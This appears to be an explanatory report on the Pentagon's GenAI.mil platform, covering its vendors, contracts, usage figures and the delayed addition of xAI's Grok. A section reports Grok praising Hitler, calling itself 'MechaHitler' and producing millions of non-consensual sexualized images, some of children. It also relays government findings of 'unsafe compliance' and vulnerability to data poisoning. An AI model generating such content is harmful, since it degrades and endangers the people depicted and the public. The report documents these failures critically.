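# GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, and its vendors

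## What GenAI.mil is and which contracts lie behind it

GenAI.mil is a website that gives staff of the US Department of Defense access to commercial AI models for unclassified work. About three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use it. It opened on 9 December 2025 with a single product, a government version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok became available on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over the terms of use ended that plan. In September 2026, the site had more than two million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

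In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order rebranding the Department of Defense as the Department of War. Its officials now use the new name, but changing the legal name requires an act of Congress. "The Pentagon" refers to the department under either name.

### Using the platform

To use GenAI.mil, a person needs a common access card (the military's standard identity card) and a computer on the department's nonclassified network. In the first days, visitors found Gemini for Government, a notice that other American models would follow, and a green banner reminding them what they could and could not share, according to *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* (Lopez, 2025), an article from the Pentagon's own news service.

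Google Cloud (2025) suggested mostly office work, such as summarizing policy handbooks, drawing up compliance checklists, pulling key terms out of a statement of work, or drafting risk assessments for operational planning. Gemini for Government also lets users create agents, which are AI models that carry out a task in several steps. On GenAI.mil, an agent is usually a custom assistant that a user builds without writing code.

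Two features are meant to keep the answers tied to real documents. With retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a set of documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. Web grounding does the same with web content found through Google Search, and the model cites what it used. The Department of War's launch release, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), says that grounding makes the outputs reliable and "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations", meaning statements that a model makes up. The release gives no error rate with or without grounding. The tool carried a reminder to double-check everything.

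The Pentagon certified all the tools on GenAI.mil for Impact Level 5, its highest security grade for cloud services that hold sensitive but unclassified data. Users may therefore enter controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is material that law or policy requires the government to protect, such as personnel records. They may not enter classified information, which belongs on separate networks whose cloud services need Level 6 or 7. Google promised never to train its public models on the department's data.

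A Level 5 grade concerns where data is stored and who can access it. It doesn't show that a model's answers are right, and a chatbot with the grade can still invent a regulation.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is in charge of GenAI.mil. Google says the CDAO selected Gemini, and the CDAO lists the site's launch in its published history. The launch release credits the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which the CDAO had created to try out generative AI in 15 kinds of use, with $100 million across fiscal years 2024 and 2025, according to Defense Daily's *CDAO Creates Rapid Capabilities Cell*. The two accounts are compatible because by the time of the launch the CDAO had moved under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the cell worked in the same part of the department.

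The CDAO has since added a GenAI.mil Task Force, which works with units such as the 82nd Airborne Division to fit AI into their routines, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). In June 2026, the CDAO announced that it was moving GAMECHANGER, an application for searching the department's policies, onto GenAI.mil, which it called the department's official enterprise AI platform (CDAO, 2026).

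In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, under President Trump's direction to replace "artificial intelligence" in federal terminology. Existing programs and partnerships continue under the new name, according to the announcement reprinted by Soldier Systems (2026). The old name appears in earlier contracts and announcements.

### The earlier chatbots

The Pentagon had been experimenting with generative AI for more than two years before GenAI.mil opened. In August 2023 it set up Task Force Lima, under the CDAO, to work out where the technology could help and what risks it brought. Meanwhile, the services adopted their own tools. The Air Force built NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot named after the department's unclassified network, NIPRNet. The Army built CamoGPT and also bought access to Ask Sage, a commercial service that offers models from several companies.

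Which generative AI models an employee could use depended on where they worked. In July 2025 the CDAO (2025) was offering general-purpose models to the combatant commands, the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff through an Army workspace that ran on Ask Sage. Everyone else had only the models inside particular data systems, such as the Advana analytics platform or the Maven Smart System. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* (2026) describes the services' rules and routes to generative AI as largely fragmented, with data ownership and procurement among the obstacles.

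GenAI.mil offered a shared alternative to the services' separate chatbots, but at first it only added another one, and officials raised the possibility of duplicated spending. By early February 2026, every branch except the Coast Guard had adopted it as its main AI platform. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was developing a tool called Ask Hamilton. The Navy made GenAI.mil mandatory, and the Air Force began to retire NIPRGPT. The consolidation is incomplete because the Army let its people keep using the models they already had.

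### The launch

Michael announced the platform on 9 December 2025 in a speech at DefenseTalks, a conference in Washington. He said three million people would have AI on their desktops by the end of that week. He also said the department had "very little to show" for the previous five years, although the military services had built their own chatbots in that time. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025), he named three classes of use: organizational, intelligence and warfighting.

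Only the organizational class fit the platform well at launch. Intelligence analysis and operational planning rely heavily on classified material, which GenAI.mil could not take. Michael planned to begin with the three million and then bring the models to higher classification levels. Google described Gemini as helping to onboard staff and move contracts along, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was already promoting more ambitious uses. Axios' *U.S. military to use Google Gemini for new AI platform* (2025) quotes a video in which he told employees that they could use Gemini to "even analyze video or imagery".

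Hegseth also sent a memorandum to all personnel on the same day. According to *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025), he wrote that the service was immediately available to all service members, civilians and contractors, that it could handle CUI, and that Gemini was the first of several applications to come. He told employees to "log in, learn it and incorporate it into your workflows immediately", and said AI should be in their "battle rhythm every single day". The Pentagon put up posters and offered free training. Some employees had already seen a pop-up invitation and mistaken it for a cybersecurity test.

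The order is unusual in that it prescribes a tool without specifying its purpose. Hegseth mentioned writing, research and formatting, but left each office to work out what it should do differently.

### The money

In July 2025, five months before the launch, the CDAO announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. The companies were to develop AI agents for military and administrative work. xAI was a late addition to the group, and OpenAI had won a similar contract in June, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools*.

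Google's award is a prototype "other transaction agreement" (HQ0883-25-9-0013), a kind of contract outside the normal federal procurement rules that agencies use to try out new technology. *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013* (2025), an entry in HigherGov's database of government contracts, reproduces the Pentagon's notice of the award, which gives its value as $200,000,000. This is the contract's ceiling, the most that the government can spend under it. At signing the Pentagon committed $1,999,998, about 1% of the ceiling, from its research and development funds.

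eWeek's *Pentagon Deploys Google's Gemini AI to 3 Million Workers* described GenAI.mil as the fruition of "a $200 million contract". The phrase was misleading about the sum, because 99% of it was for later spending that the Pentagon never had to make. It may also be misleading about the purpose, since the notice describes the development of prototypes for "warfighting and enterprise domains" and doesn't mention a subscription for the whole workforce. The awards and the platform are related, since the same office handled both and all four companies were at one time due to appear on the site. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) presents the company's earlier pilot with the CDAO as work that the new deployment builds on, but doesn't show that the pilot pays for the deployment.

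The announcements and award notices do not identify the contract that pays for GenAI.mil. Google did not name a contract or give a price when it announced the deployment.

The department may pay almost nothing for the software. In 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, negotiated nominal prices for federal agencies. Its agreement with Google sets the price of Gemini for Government at $0.47 per agency through 2026. Similar agreements set the price of ChatGPT at $1 per agency and that of Grok at $0.42. Gemini for Government is the product that opened on GenAI.mil, and the CDAO said in July 2025 that it was working with the GSA to use the government's joint buying power. Neither the Pentagon nor Google has confirmed that the military got Gemini on those terms. If it did, the price after the offer ends will matter more than the current one, because by then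 millions of people will have built the product into their work.

The Army has already found that heavy AI use can be costly. Vendors commonly meter AI by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. In May 2026 the Army's chief information officer announced unlimited tokens, but by mid-June the pool was empty and the limits were back, according to an email quoted in *U.S. Army finds out unlimited isn't* (Weisberger, 2026). The Army's token pool was separate from GenAI.mil.

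It is also unclear what became of the 2025 prototype agreements. In its notice, the Pentagon estimated that Google would finish in July 2026, but the contract record in the same HigherGov entry, last modified in August 2025, gives an end date of 14 July 2027. Google's agreement may still be running, or the work may have ended with no successor announced. A successful prototype agreement can lead to a production contract without a new competition, so the difference matters to Google's rivals.

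The federal budget does not show what GenAI.mil costs either. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) requests $58.5 billion for AI and the command networks that depend on it. It lists GenAI.mil among the things the money would support, but its discussion of AI gives no separate figure for the platform. GovCIO's *FY27 Budget Maps Out Plans for Federal IT Modernization* quotes similar budget language about "continued support for the GenAI.mil platform", also without an amount.

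The $58.5 billion is a poor measure of GenAI.mil's scale. It includes $46.0 billion for an "AI Arsenal" of government-owned supercomputing, which depends on a special spending bill that Congress had not passed when the Pentagon made its request. Another $6.8 billion is for putting AI into the department's platforms, systems and workflows. A chatbot service seems most likely to fall under this category, but the category covers everything from business software to sensors.

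*The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) argued that the strain would show instead in the operations and maintenance account. Commands buy most of their AI software with this money, which also pays for training and repairs, and the war with Iran had drained it. Lackey works for Onebrief, which sells planning software to those commands, and he acknowledged the commercial interest. His point about the accounts is still reasonable, and it would apply to GenAI.mil if its costs ever moved from a central budget to the units that use it.

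### The January 2026 strategy memorandum

On 9 January 2026, a month after the launch, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the whole department. The memorandum (Department of War, 2026) made GenAI.mil one of seven "pace-setting projects" and called for its models to reach three million personnel "at all classification levels", well beyond what Level 5 permits. Three days later, in a speech at SpaceX, Hegseth named Cameron Stanley as the new head of the CDAO and promised leading models on every classified and unclassified network "very soon" (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*).

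Two of the memorandum's orders directly concern vendors. In one, Hegseth directed the CDAO to arrange with AI companies for their latest models to be "deployed within 30 days of public release", and he made this a primary criterion for future purchases. The order does not by itself bind companies, but a vendor whose government version lags far behind its public one should lose business to a vendor that keeps up.

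Thirty days is a short time for security approval and testing on a system of this size. Hegseth anticipated this objection, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." He also set up a board with the power to waive any requirement not set by statute. He directed that future funding depend mainly on measures of usage and mission effect, which gives the people who run GenAI.mil a good reason to want high user numbers.

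The other order concerns what the models may be used for. AI companies normally attach a usage policy to their products, which can prohibit uses that the law allows. Hegseth wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every department contract for AI services.

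Under such a clause, the vendor sets no limits beyond the law. In day-to-day operations, the Pentagon's own lawyers will decide what the law allows, since a company can see little of how the military uses its model, especially on a classified network. Hegseth did not supply the wording, and it varies among the contracts that followed. Anthropic refused to give up its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded with a supply-chain risk designation, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, which bars the supplier's products from those systems.

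## Google's Gemini: the first model and how it has been used

Gemini was the only commercial chatbot on GenAI.mil for almost nine months, until ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August 2026. Most of the evidence about the platform, including the first users' complaints and the claims of time saved, is therefore about Gemini.

### Why Google came first

Most of the public explanation for choosing Gemini comes from Google. In its announcement, Google Cloud attributed the choice to Gemini's Level 5 authorization, its usefulness for routine office work, and the company's ability to serve a very large workforce and keep adding new models. Google's commercial cloud also had FedRAMP High authorization, the strictest level for unclassified data in the government-wide federal security program.

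The security approvals probably mattered a lot because the department was in a hurry. The platform opened 54 days after the launch order, according to *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Joshua Marcuse, who wrote it, is director of defense strategy at Google Public Sector, so he saw the work up close and has an interest in making it look impressive. If his count is right, the order came in mid-October 2025, and a company without Level 5 approval would have had less than eight weeks to get it. That could explain Google's head start even if the CDAO never judged Gemini to be the best model.

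Air Force staff at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts also worked on the launch. According to Lane's *Hanscom-based Cyber and Networks division key to AI innovation*, their program manager, Maj. Gage Egierski, credited the CDAO and its AI Rapid Capabilities Cell with leading it. He expected to add other companies' models during the year, depending on the department's priorities and user feedback.

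Google promised never to train its public models on the department's data. The promise doesn't cover how long Google or the Pentagon keeps users' prompts or who can read them, and users were asking about both within days.

### What Gemini does on the platform

The basic service is a chat window where users type questions or instructions and can upload files for the model to summarize, compare or rewrite. Marcuse said users had uploaded more than 11 million documents by August 2026. The model can also use web search results to ground its answers. Axios reported that Hegseth's launch video promoted "deep research", which in Google's products is a mode where the model runs a series of searches and writes up what it finds.

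The largest addition came on 10 March 2026, when Google introduced Agent Designer. A user describes a repetitive task in ordinary language, and the software builds an assistant to carry it out. In *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026), a Google vice president, suggested using these agents for office work: drafting award submissions, listing the action items from a team call, and breaking a large project into a checklist with dates. Google has a separate agreement to supply classified networks.

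New versions of the model have reached the platform at very different speeds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in public preview on 19 February 2026, when GitHub (2026) began offering it to programmers. It became generally available on GenAI.mil in April, about eight weeks later and well beyond the 30 days that Hegseth's January memorandum allowed. But military users had already had the model in preview for several weeks, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). The delay until that preview was shorter and may have been within the 30-day limit.

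According to Marcuse, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of its faster and cheaper models, to the public and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026. He called this unprecedented and expected simultaneous release to become normal. He said that a year earlier, many vendors had planned to charge the government for upgrades, if they offered them at all. The release shows that the 30-day rule is achievable, though one case doesn't establish a pattern.

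### The first users

On 18 December 2025, nine days after the launch, DefenseScoop published *The era of GenAI.mil is here*, which includes interviews with officials, troops and industry experts. Most interviewees spoke anonymously because they lacked permission to talk to the press. The interviews are a good guide to what could go wrong, but they can't show how common each complaint was.

The pop-up inviting people to use the platform showed a link with the line "I want YOU to use AI" below it. A senior Army official said people in his office wondered whether someone had hacked them. Hegseth's email and posters around the Pentagon settled that worry by the next morning, according to an official account from Joint Base San Antonio.

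The lack of training took longer to fix. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force said the tool had been "shoved into our face" with no instruction, and he decided not to use it until someone told him which tasks it was for. GenAI.mil had an online training page, but interviewees wanted something closer to the training the military provides with its other equipment. Google and the CDAO later ran regular classes and office hours. At an event transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Winning the Innovation Competition* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for an hour-long course with Google by June 2026 and that others were on a waiting list. He claimed about 30 times as many users at the time.

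The GenAI.mil Task Force places experts inside units, which comes closer to what the Air Force leader asked for but is hard to extend to three million people. The CDAO set it up in May 2026 as a 180-day pilot, ExecutiveGov reported. Officials told Collins that task force members at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, had cut some workflows from days to minutes, but Collins does not identify the workflows.

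One defense official complained that colleagues were "furious" because GenAI.mil did less than NIPRGPT, the Air Force chatbot it was replacing, but a senior Army official called Gemini "one of the better, if not the best, model we've received so far". They could both be right, since the Army official was praising the model's prose and the defense official was talking about the tools around it. The department's earlier systems, for instance, let a unit assemble its own collection of documents for the software to search. Agent Designer later added features to Google's product, but the Air Force went ahead with retiring NIPRGPT, so its users had to move whether or not they had regained all the tools they had lost.

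The same official objected most strongly to web grounding. He said that Gemini drew on stored copies of web pages unless the user turned the feature off, and that new users wouldn't know to look for the setting. He called this "catastrophic for accuracy in any context". The warning is fair for questions about doctrine or regulations, where an outdated page can make a wrong answer look well sourced, but it is too broad, since someone researching a commercial product needs the web. Google replied that the platform used retrieval-augmented generation across several kinds of media and pointed to a document on how it curated its index, but did not answer the reporters' specific questions.

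The Pentagon later moved GAMECHANGER onto the platform, which added more than 50,000 official defense policy documents. This helps people who know to search there, but it doesn't address the default that the official objected to.

Another defense official worried about depending on vendors and called the site "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into". The Pentagon responded by adding more vendors, and at launch the site's menu already listed Grok, ChatGPT and Claude as coming. Having several chatbots makes it easier to put a question to a different one, but it may not help much if an office has built its routines around agents made with Google's tool and can't transfer them. Marcuse himself advised government leaders to avoid proprietary data formats that tie them to one vendor.

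Several people also asked who could see their prompts. Tyler Saltsman, whose company EdgeRunner AI builds competing systems for the military, said users naturally paste in too much, including planning details and internal emails. Google's promise about training addresses part of this concern. Some troops had also been doing the same paperwork on public chatbots, where the risk of a leak was greater.

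The most enthusiastic user in the interviews was an infantry corporal who had used Gemini to write standard operating procedures for his company. He gave it an outline and specific instructions, and he proofread everything. The output included points he hadn't considered. A reservist who used it for 60-day training plans found the results acceptable but generic and lacking the military's doctrinal terms, though he still expected it to save him time. Others were using it for performance reviews, memorandums and orders. They were less sure about using it for rifle range safety worksheets or weather analyses for drone flights, where an unnoticed mistake could injure someone.

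Michael's office did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions before publication. In February 2026, DefenseScoop found that the department was still saying little about how it was resolving such concerns. At the Hudson Institute in June, an interviewer asked Michael about hallucinations. He said that everything carried risks, that the policies were clear, and that the same rules applied to a web browser. The comparison covers employees who misuse the software but not errors in the text it generates, because a browser doesn't write documents for its users.

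### How many people use it

Officials often compare the platform's growth with a baseline of 80,000 users. Gemini was on GenAI.mil from the first day, so The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (2026) is wrong to describe this as the number of users at launch, before Gemini arrived.

The 80,000 were users of earlier military tools. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports that James Mazol, Michael's deputy, said on 22 September 2026 that about 80,000 people were using "homebrew, bespoke models" when the second Trump administration took office in January 2025. Michael has given later dates for the same figure. In May 2026 he dated it to "a year ago", according to *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026), and in June he dated it to December 2025. In all three accounts,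 the figure describes the department before GenAI.mil.

The later figures rise, but officials were not always counting the same thing. The April figure in the table comes from Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | What the official described | Share of three million | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
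| 2 February | 1.1 million | Unique users to date | 37% | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | 40% | DefenseScoop |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" | 50% | Hudson Institute |
| 23 June | 1.6 million | People who have used the site | 53% | CDAO |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | People who have used the site | 57% | Harper |
| 22 September | About 500,000 | People using it nearly every day | 17% | Harper |
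| 24 September (reported) | More than 2 million | Users in one week | 67% | Graham |

The February, April and late June figures can reasonably be compared with the 1.7 million in September, because each appears to count everyone who has used the site at least once. Such a total can only rise, and it includes people who tried Gemini on the day Hegseth told them to and never used it again. Orders from above also contributed to the total, since the Navy made the platform mandatory and the Marine Corps announced it in a message to the whole force.

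Michael's June figure of 1.5 million daily users almost certainly belongs in the same series, with "every day" added by mistake. Eleven days later, the CDAO said that just over 1.6 million people had ever used the site. If both statements were true, more than nine in ten of those people were using it daily. Three months after that, Mazol counted only half a million near-daily users.

The volume of use supports the same conclusion. The CDAO reported "tens of millions of prompts" over the first six months. That is an average of about 12 to 60 prompts for each of 1.6 million people, or at most two or three a week. Some people were using Gemini heavily, so many others must have used it very little.

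The figure of two million users in a week is harder to reconcile with other counts. A weekly count can't exceed the number of people who have ever used the site, yet Mazol had put that total at 1.7 million only two days before the report. His figure may have been old. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported nearly the same total at the start of July, and the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August could have attracted many new users. The two officials may also have counted users differently. Until the Pentagon explains the gap, the half million near-daily users are the better guide to how routine AI use has become, although that number is also one official's estimate.

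The shares also depend on the workforce figure used. Mazol used three million and Michael three and a half million, while Marcuse's statement that 1.7 million is "more than 42 percent" of the defense population implies about four million. Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, used Michael's numbers and calculated 43% in June, but a base of three million gives 50%. Full adoption isn't a sensible target because, as Glassman pointed out, many of the department's people are mechanics who don't spend the day at a computer.

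### Agents and reports to Congress

In April 2026, about six weeks after Agent Designer appeared, Glassman announced that personnel had built 100,000 agents. By June the CDAO was citing hundreds of thousands. An agent can be little more than a saved set of instructions. The figures show that people found the tool easy to use, but not how many agents anyone used more than once or how many did the same job.

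The best-known claim about time saved concerns reports that Congress requires from the Pentagon. At the Hudson Institute, Michael described a hypothetical employee who loads the source papers into the system and has it draft an annual report, taking five hours instead of 200. He didn't name a report, cite a measurement, or say whether the five hours included checking the draft, which could take longer than writing it.

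Glassman's example involved a real report, although he didn't say which one. The team writing it had lost people, so he told them to use GenAI.mil and do their best. About a week later, they told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Their opinion carries some weight because they knew the earlier reports, but they were judging their own work for a superior who had told them to use the tool. Glassman said there might never be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, any more than for the switch from typewriters to Microsoft Word.

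An office should be able to do some measurement, for example by recording the staff hours for this year's report and last year's and having someone outside the team count the errors in both. The Navy has started an AI Efficiency Challenge with a four-step method for documenting gains, according to a notice published alongside Collins's article.

Even if Michael's figures are right, the direct saving would be modest for such a large department. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted about 1,400 required reports in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. If Gemini saved 195 hours on each, it would save 273,000 hours a year, or roughly 130 full-time jobs. The case for AI drafting depends more on the many smaller documents, for which there is no count.

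Quality matters more in these reports than in most paperwork because lawmakers rely on them to see what the military is doing and how it spends money. AI Directory, summarizing Ars Technica's *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress*, wrote that the Pentagon had not clearly described how it catches errors before the reports go out. Rogelberg likewise wrote that the quality of the work was unproven, and got no comment from the department. The Next Web noted that no error rates had been published but considered the risk fairly low, since a human reviewer can catch a wrong statistic in a draft. But the reviewer needs enough time to do so, and Glassman's team turned to AI because it was short of people.

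In a March 2026 GAO report that Rogelberg describes, experts warned that AI could produce false information by accident or by design, and the GAO asked the White House budget office for better guidance on privacy. The GAO's October report covered the Pentagon's own AI projects, including systems for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage. Officials told the auditors that these projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines for responsible AI (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). That is a reason to check whether GenAI.mil's written policies work in practice, but it isn't evidence about the accuracy of Gemini's answers.

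### Computing capacity

Wider use of the platform could strain its computing capacity. So far, only about one in six of the department's people uses it nearly every day. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity," Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in September 2026, as Harper reported. He said that the shortage affected the whole industry, and that the department should match the size of the model to the task to hold down running costs. Summarizing a meeting, for example, rarely needs the most powerful model.

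Marcuse agreed that demand for computing would far exceed what the government could supply, but he wants the Pentagon to move away from government-only data centers and find secure ways to use ordinary commercial ones. Google would stand to gain from that. Michael had already argued in June that secret and top secret work needs a separate cloud, cut off from other networks, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*. That objection applies less to GenAI.mil, which handles only unclassified work and already runs Gemini on Google's commercial cloud.

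Stanley's advice is also hard to reconcile with the January memorandum, which ties funding to usage and so rewards using AI even for tasks that could be done just as well without it.

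## xAI's Grok: announced in January, available in August

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and built into his social network, X. On 22 December 2025, 13 days after GenAI.mil opened, the Pentagon announced an agreement to add Grok to the platform in early 2026. On 12 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a speech at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, that Grok "will go live later this month", as Lopez reported. It went live on 31 August, more than seven months after the speech.

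Many accounts of Grok's addition to GenAI.mil leave out the earlier agreement with xAI. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes Hegseth as announcing the addition in January, but *Pentagon taps Musk's xAI to boost sensitive government workflows, support military operations* (Chu, 2025) had reported the deal three weeks before.

### What the Pentagon promised and what arrived

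The Department of War's December announcement, *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*, promised that military and civilian personnel would be able to use Grok with controlled unclassified information, at Impact Level 5, and would get "real-time global insights from the X platform". Gemini already had Level 5 approval, so the X feed was more distinctive. Posts on X are sometimes the first reports of an event abroad, but they also spread rumors and deliberate falsehoods. The announcement did not explain how users would know which posts were reliable.

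The Level 5 access arrived in August, but the X feed may not have. In its launch release, the Department of War listed a "deep-thinking" capability, a choice of reasoning modes (Auto, Fast and Expert), customizable workspaces, long-running projects, and reusable "playbooks" for recording how an office does its work. It suggested that acquisition staff use Grok for market research and that logisticians use it for supply-chain management. Neither the release nor Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, from the department's news service, mentioned X. The feed could exist anyway, but officials had called it "a decisive information advantage" in December and would probably have advertised it if it had been ready.

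The release also didn't identify the version of Grok. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether it met Hegseth's 30-day target for new models.

The Pentagon lists the supplier of Grok for Government as Starshield AI, one of several names for Musk's AI business. Vincent describes the product as one of xAI's Grok models tailored for federal use, and reports that Musk merged xAI with SpaceX earlier in 2026. Quiroz-Gutierrez calls the company SpaceXAI, but it was still filing court papers as xAI in October.

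### The delay

Neither the Pentagon nor xAI appears to have given a public reason for the delay. Vincent's report on the launch includes none, and spokespeople for xAI and SpaceX did not respond to her questions. In the January speech, Hegseth had promised to remove barriers that slow down AI, including security authorizations, testing and contracting. Any of these could have delayed Grok, but there is no public record that any did.

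Safety concerns may explain the delay, since they did delay Grok at another agency. The General Services Administration (GSA) kept it off USAi, a site where federal employees try out AI models, largely because of such concerns, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). But the Pentagon's leaders were still eager to have it. The same article, published on 27 February, quotes spokesman Sean Parnell as saying that the department looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil "in the very near future". That week the Pentagon had also agreed to allow Grok in some of its most secret operations, according to Political Wire's *Agencies Raise Alarms About Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). If safety concerns delayed the GenAI.mil version, they probably did so in the offices that had to approve it.

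ChatGPT also became available months after its announcement, on the same day as Grok. This suggests that the delays had a shared cause, such as the work of connecting new products to the platform, rather than a problem with Grok alone. The merger with SpaceX may have complicated xAI's paperwork, but it can't explain ChatGPT's delay.

### The award and Musk's role in government

The dispute over xAI began with its prototype agreement of July 2025, one of four that the Pentagon announced together. On 10 September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and longtime critic of Musk, wrote to Hegseth to question the award. She cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said it "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract*, 2025). The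 reports she relied on also said that the Pentagon hadn't considered xAI for such a contract before March 2025 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags*, 2025).

In March 2025, Musk was helping to lead the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which was cutting federal spending. Warren wrote that he had access to sensitive contracting, national security and personnel data. By July, his company xAI had a new federal contract. Mathews (2025) described this reversal in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*. Warren asked whether officials had discussed the award with Musk while he was in government and whether DOGE had reviewed it. She also asked what work xAI would do, how the Pentagon would use Grok, and who would answer for any failures.

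Questions about Musk's influence are fair, but no public evidence shows that he intervened. The Wall Street Journal reported that the CDAO had declined to use Grok under the Biden administration because of concerns that included weak guardrails, training data that was hard to trace, and too little red teaming (attacking one's own system to find its flaws). That could explain xAI's late arrival, since a new administration that cared less about those objections could have added the company without any pressure from Musk. The value of the award doesn't point to favoritism either, since all four companies got the same ceiling. If xAI did get special treatment, it was in being admitted to the group.

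Warren also warned that Musk might use military data outside the contract. Google promised not to train its public models on the department's data, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports a similar limit for ChatGPT. The Pentagon's two announcements about Grok contain no such promise. The contract may include one, but the public can't check.

DefenseScoop's *Hegseth asked to defend Pentagon's 'uniquely troubling' deal with Musk-owned xAI* reports that a Pentagon spokesperson, when asked whether Hegseth would reply to Warren, said only that the department "responds directly to the author" of congressional letters. Warren had not written to Hegseth about the other three companies.

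### Grok's public failures

In July 2025, days after Musk boasted of improvements to Grok, the chatbot praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". This was still the latest news about xAI when the company announced its Pentagon contract on 14 July.

A second scandal broke in January 2026, when people used Grok to make sexualized images of others without their consent. By researchers' estimate, Grok made over three million such images, and over 23,000 of them showed children. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it. Britain's online safety regulator announced an investigation the same day Hegseth promised Grok to the military, according to WYSU's *Pentagon is embracing Musk's Grok AI chatbot as it draws global outcry* (2026), a reprint of an Associated Press report. xAI limited the image tools to paying users. The Pentagon did not immediately answer the AP's questions.

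Both scandals involved the public version of Grok. The Pentagon's list of features for Grok for Government doesn't include image generation, and a government version can have different instructions and filters. The scandals are better evidence of how carefully xAI tests its products than of what users will see on GenAI.mil. They still matter to a buyer because the government version may share weaknesses with the public one. SecureWorld (2026), a cybersecurity news site, asked whether military versions really differ from commercial ones or just put the same risks "behind a government login page". The Pentagon hasn't published anything that would answer this question for Grok.

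### Warnings from inside the government

The security warnings come mostly from a Wall Street Journal report that relies heavily on unnamed people familiar with the reviews. According to them, the National Security Agency (NSA) conducted a classified review of several language models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with the others, including Anthropic's Claude. The finding deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. But by the time Grok reached GenAI.mil, the review was 21 months old, a long time for a product that changes often.

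A GSA team studying AI wrote that Grok's failures reflected "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that without added protections the model was too ready to do what users asked. This is a serious criticism, but how much it matters for Grok for Government depends on the protections around that product, which the Pentagon hasn't described. The GSA said it had evaluated Grok rigorously and followed its established procedures.

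People who had reviewed Grok in a government setting also said that recent tests showed it was unusually vulnerable to "data poisoning", in which someone corrupts a model's data with false or biased material. This warning is probably the most relevant to GenAI.mil, because the tests were recent and concerned government use. It would matter more if the platform gained the promised X feed, since anyone can post on X.

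Inside the Pentagon, the team of Matthew Johnson, the department's chief of responsible AI, circulated memos questioning whether Grok met government ethics standards. Johnson resigned in mid-February 2026, partly because he felt safety had become an afterthought in the department's rush to expand AI, according to people familiar with the matter. When the Journal asked him for comment, he referred the paper to his public farewell post, which praised his team.

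Public Citizen's *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety* describes the group's third letter to the White House budget office, in which more than 30 organizations urged the government to bar Grok's deployment.

### Warren's March 2026 letter

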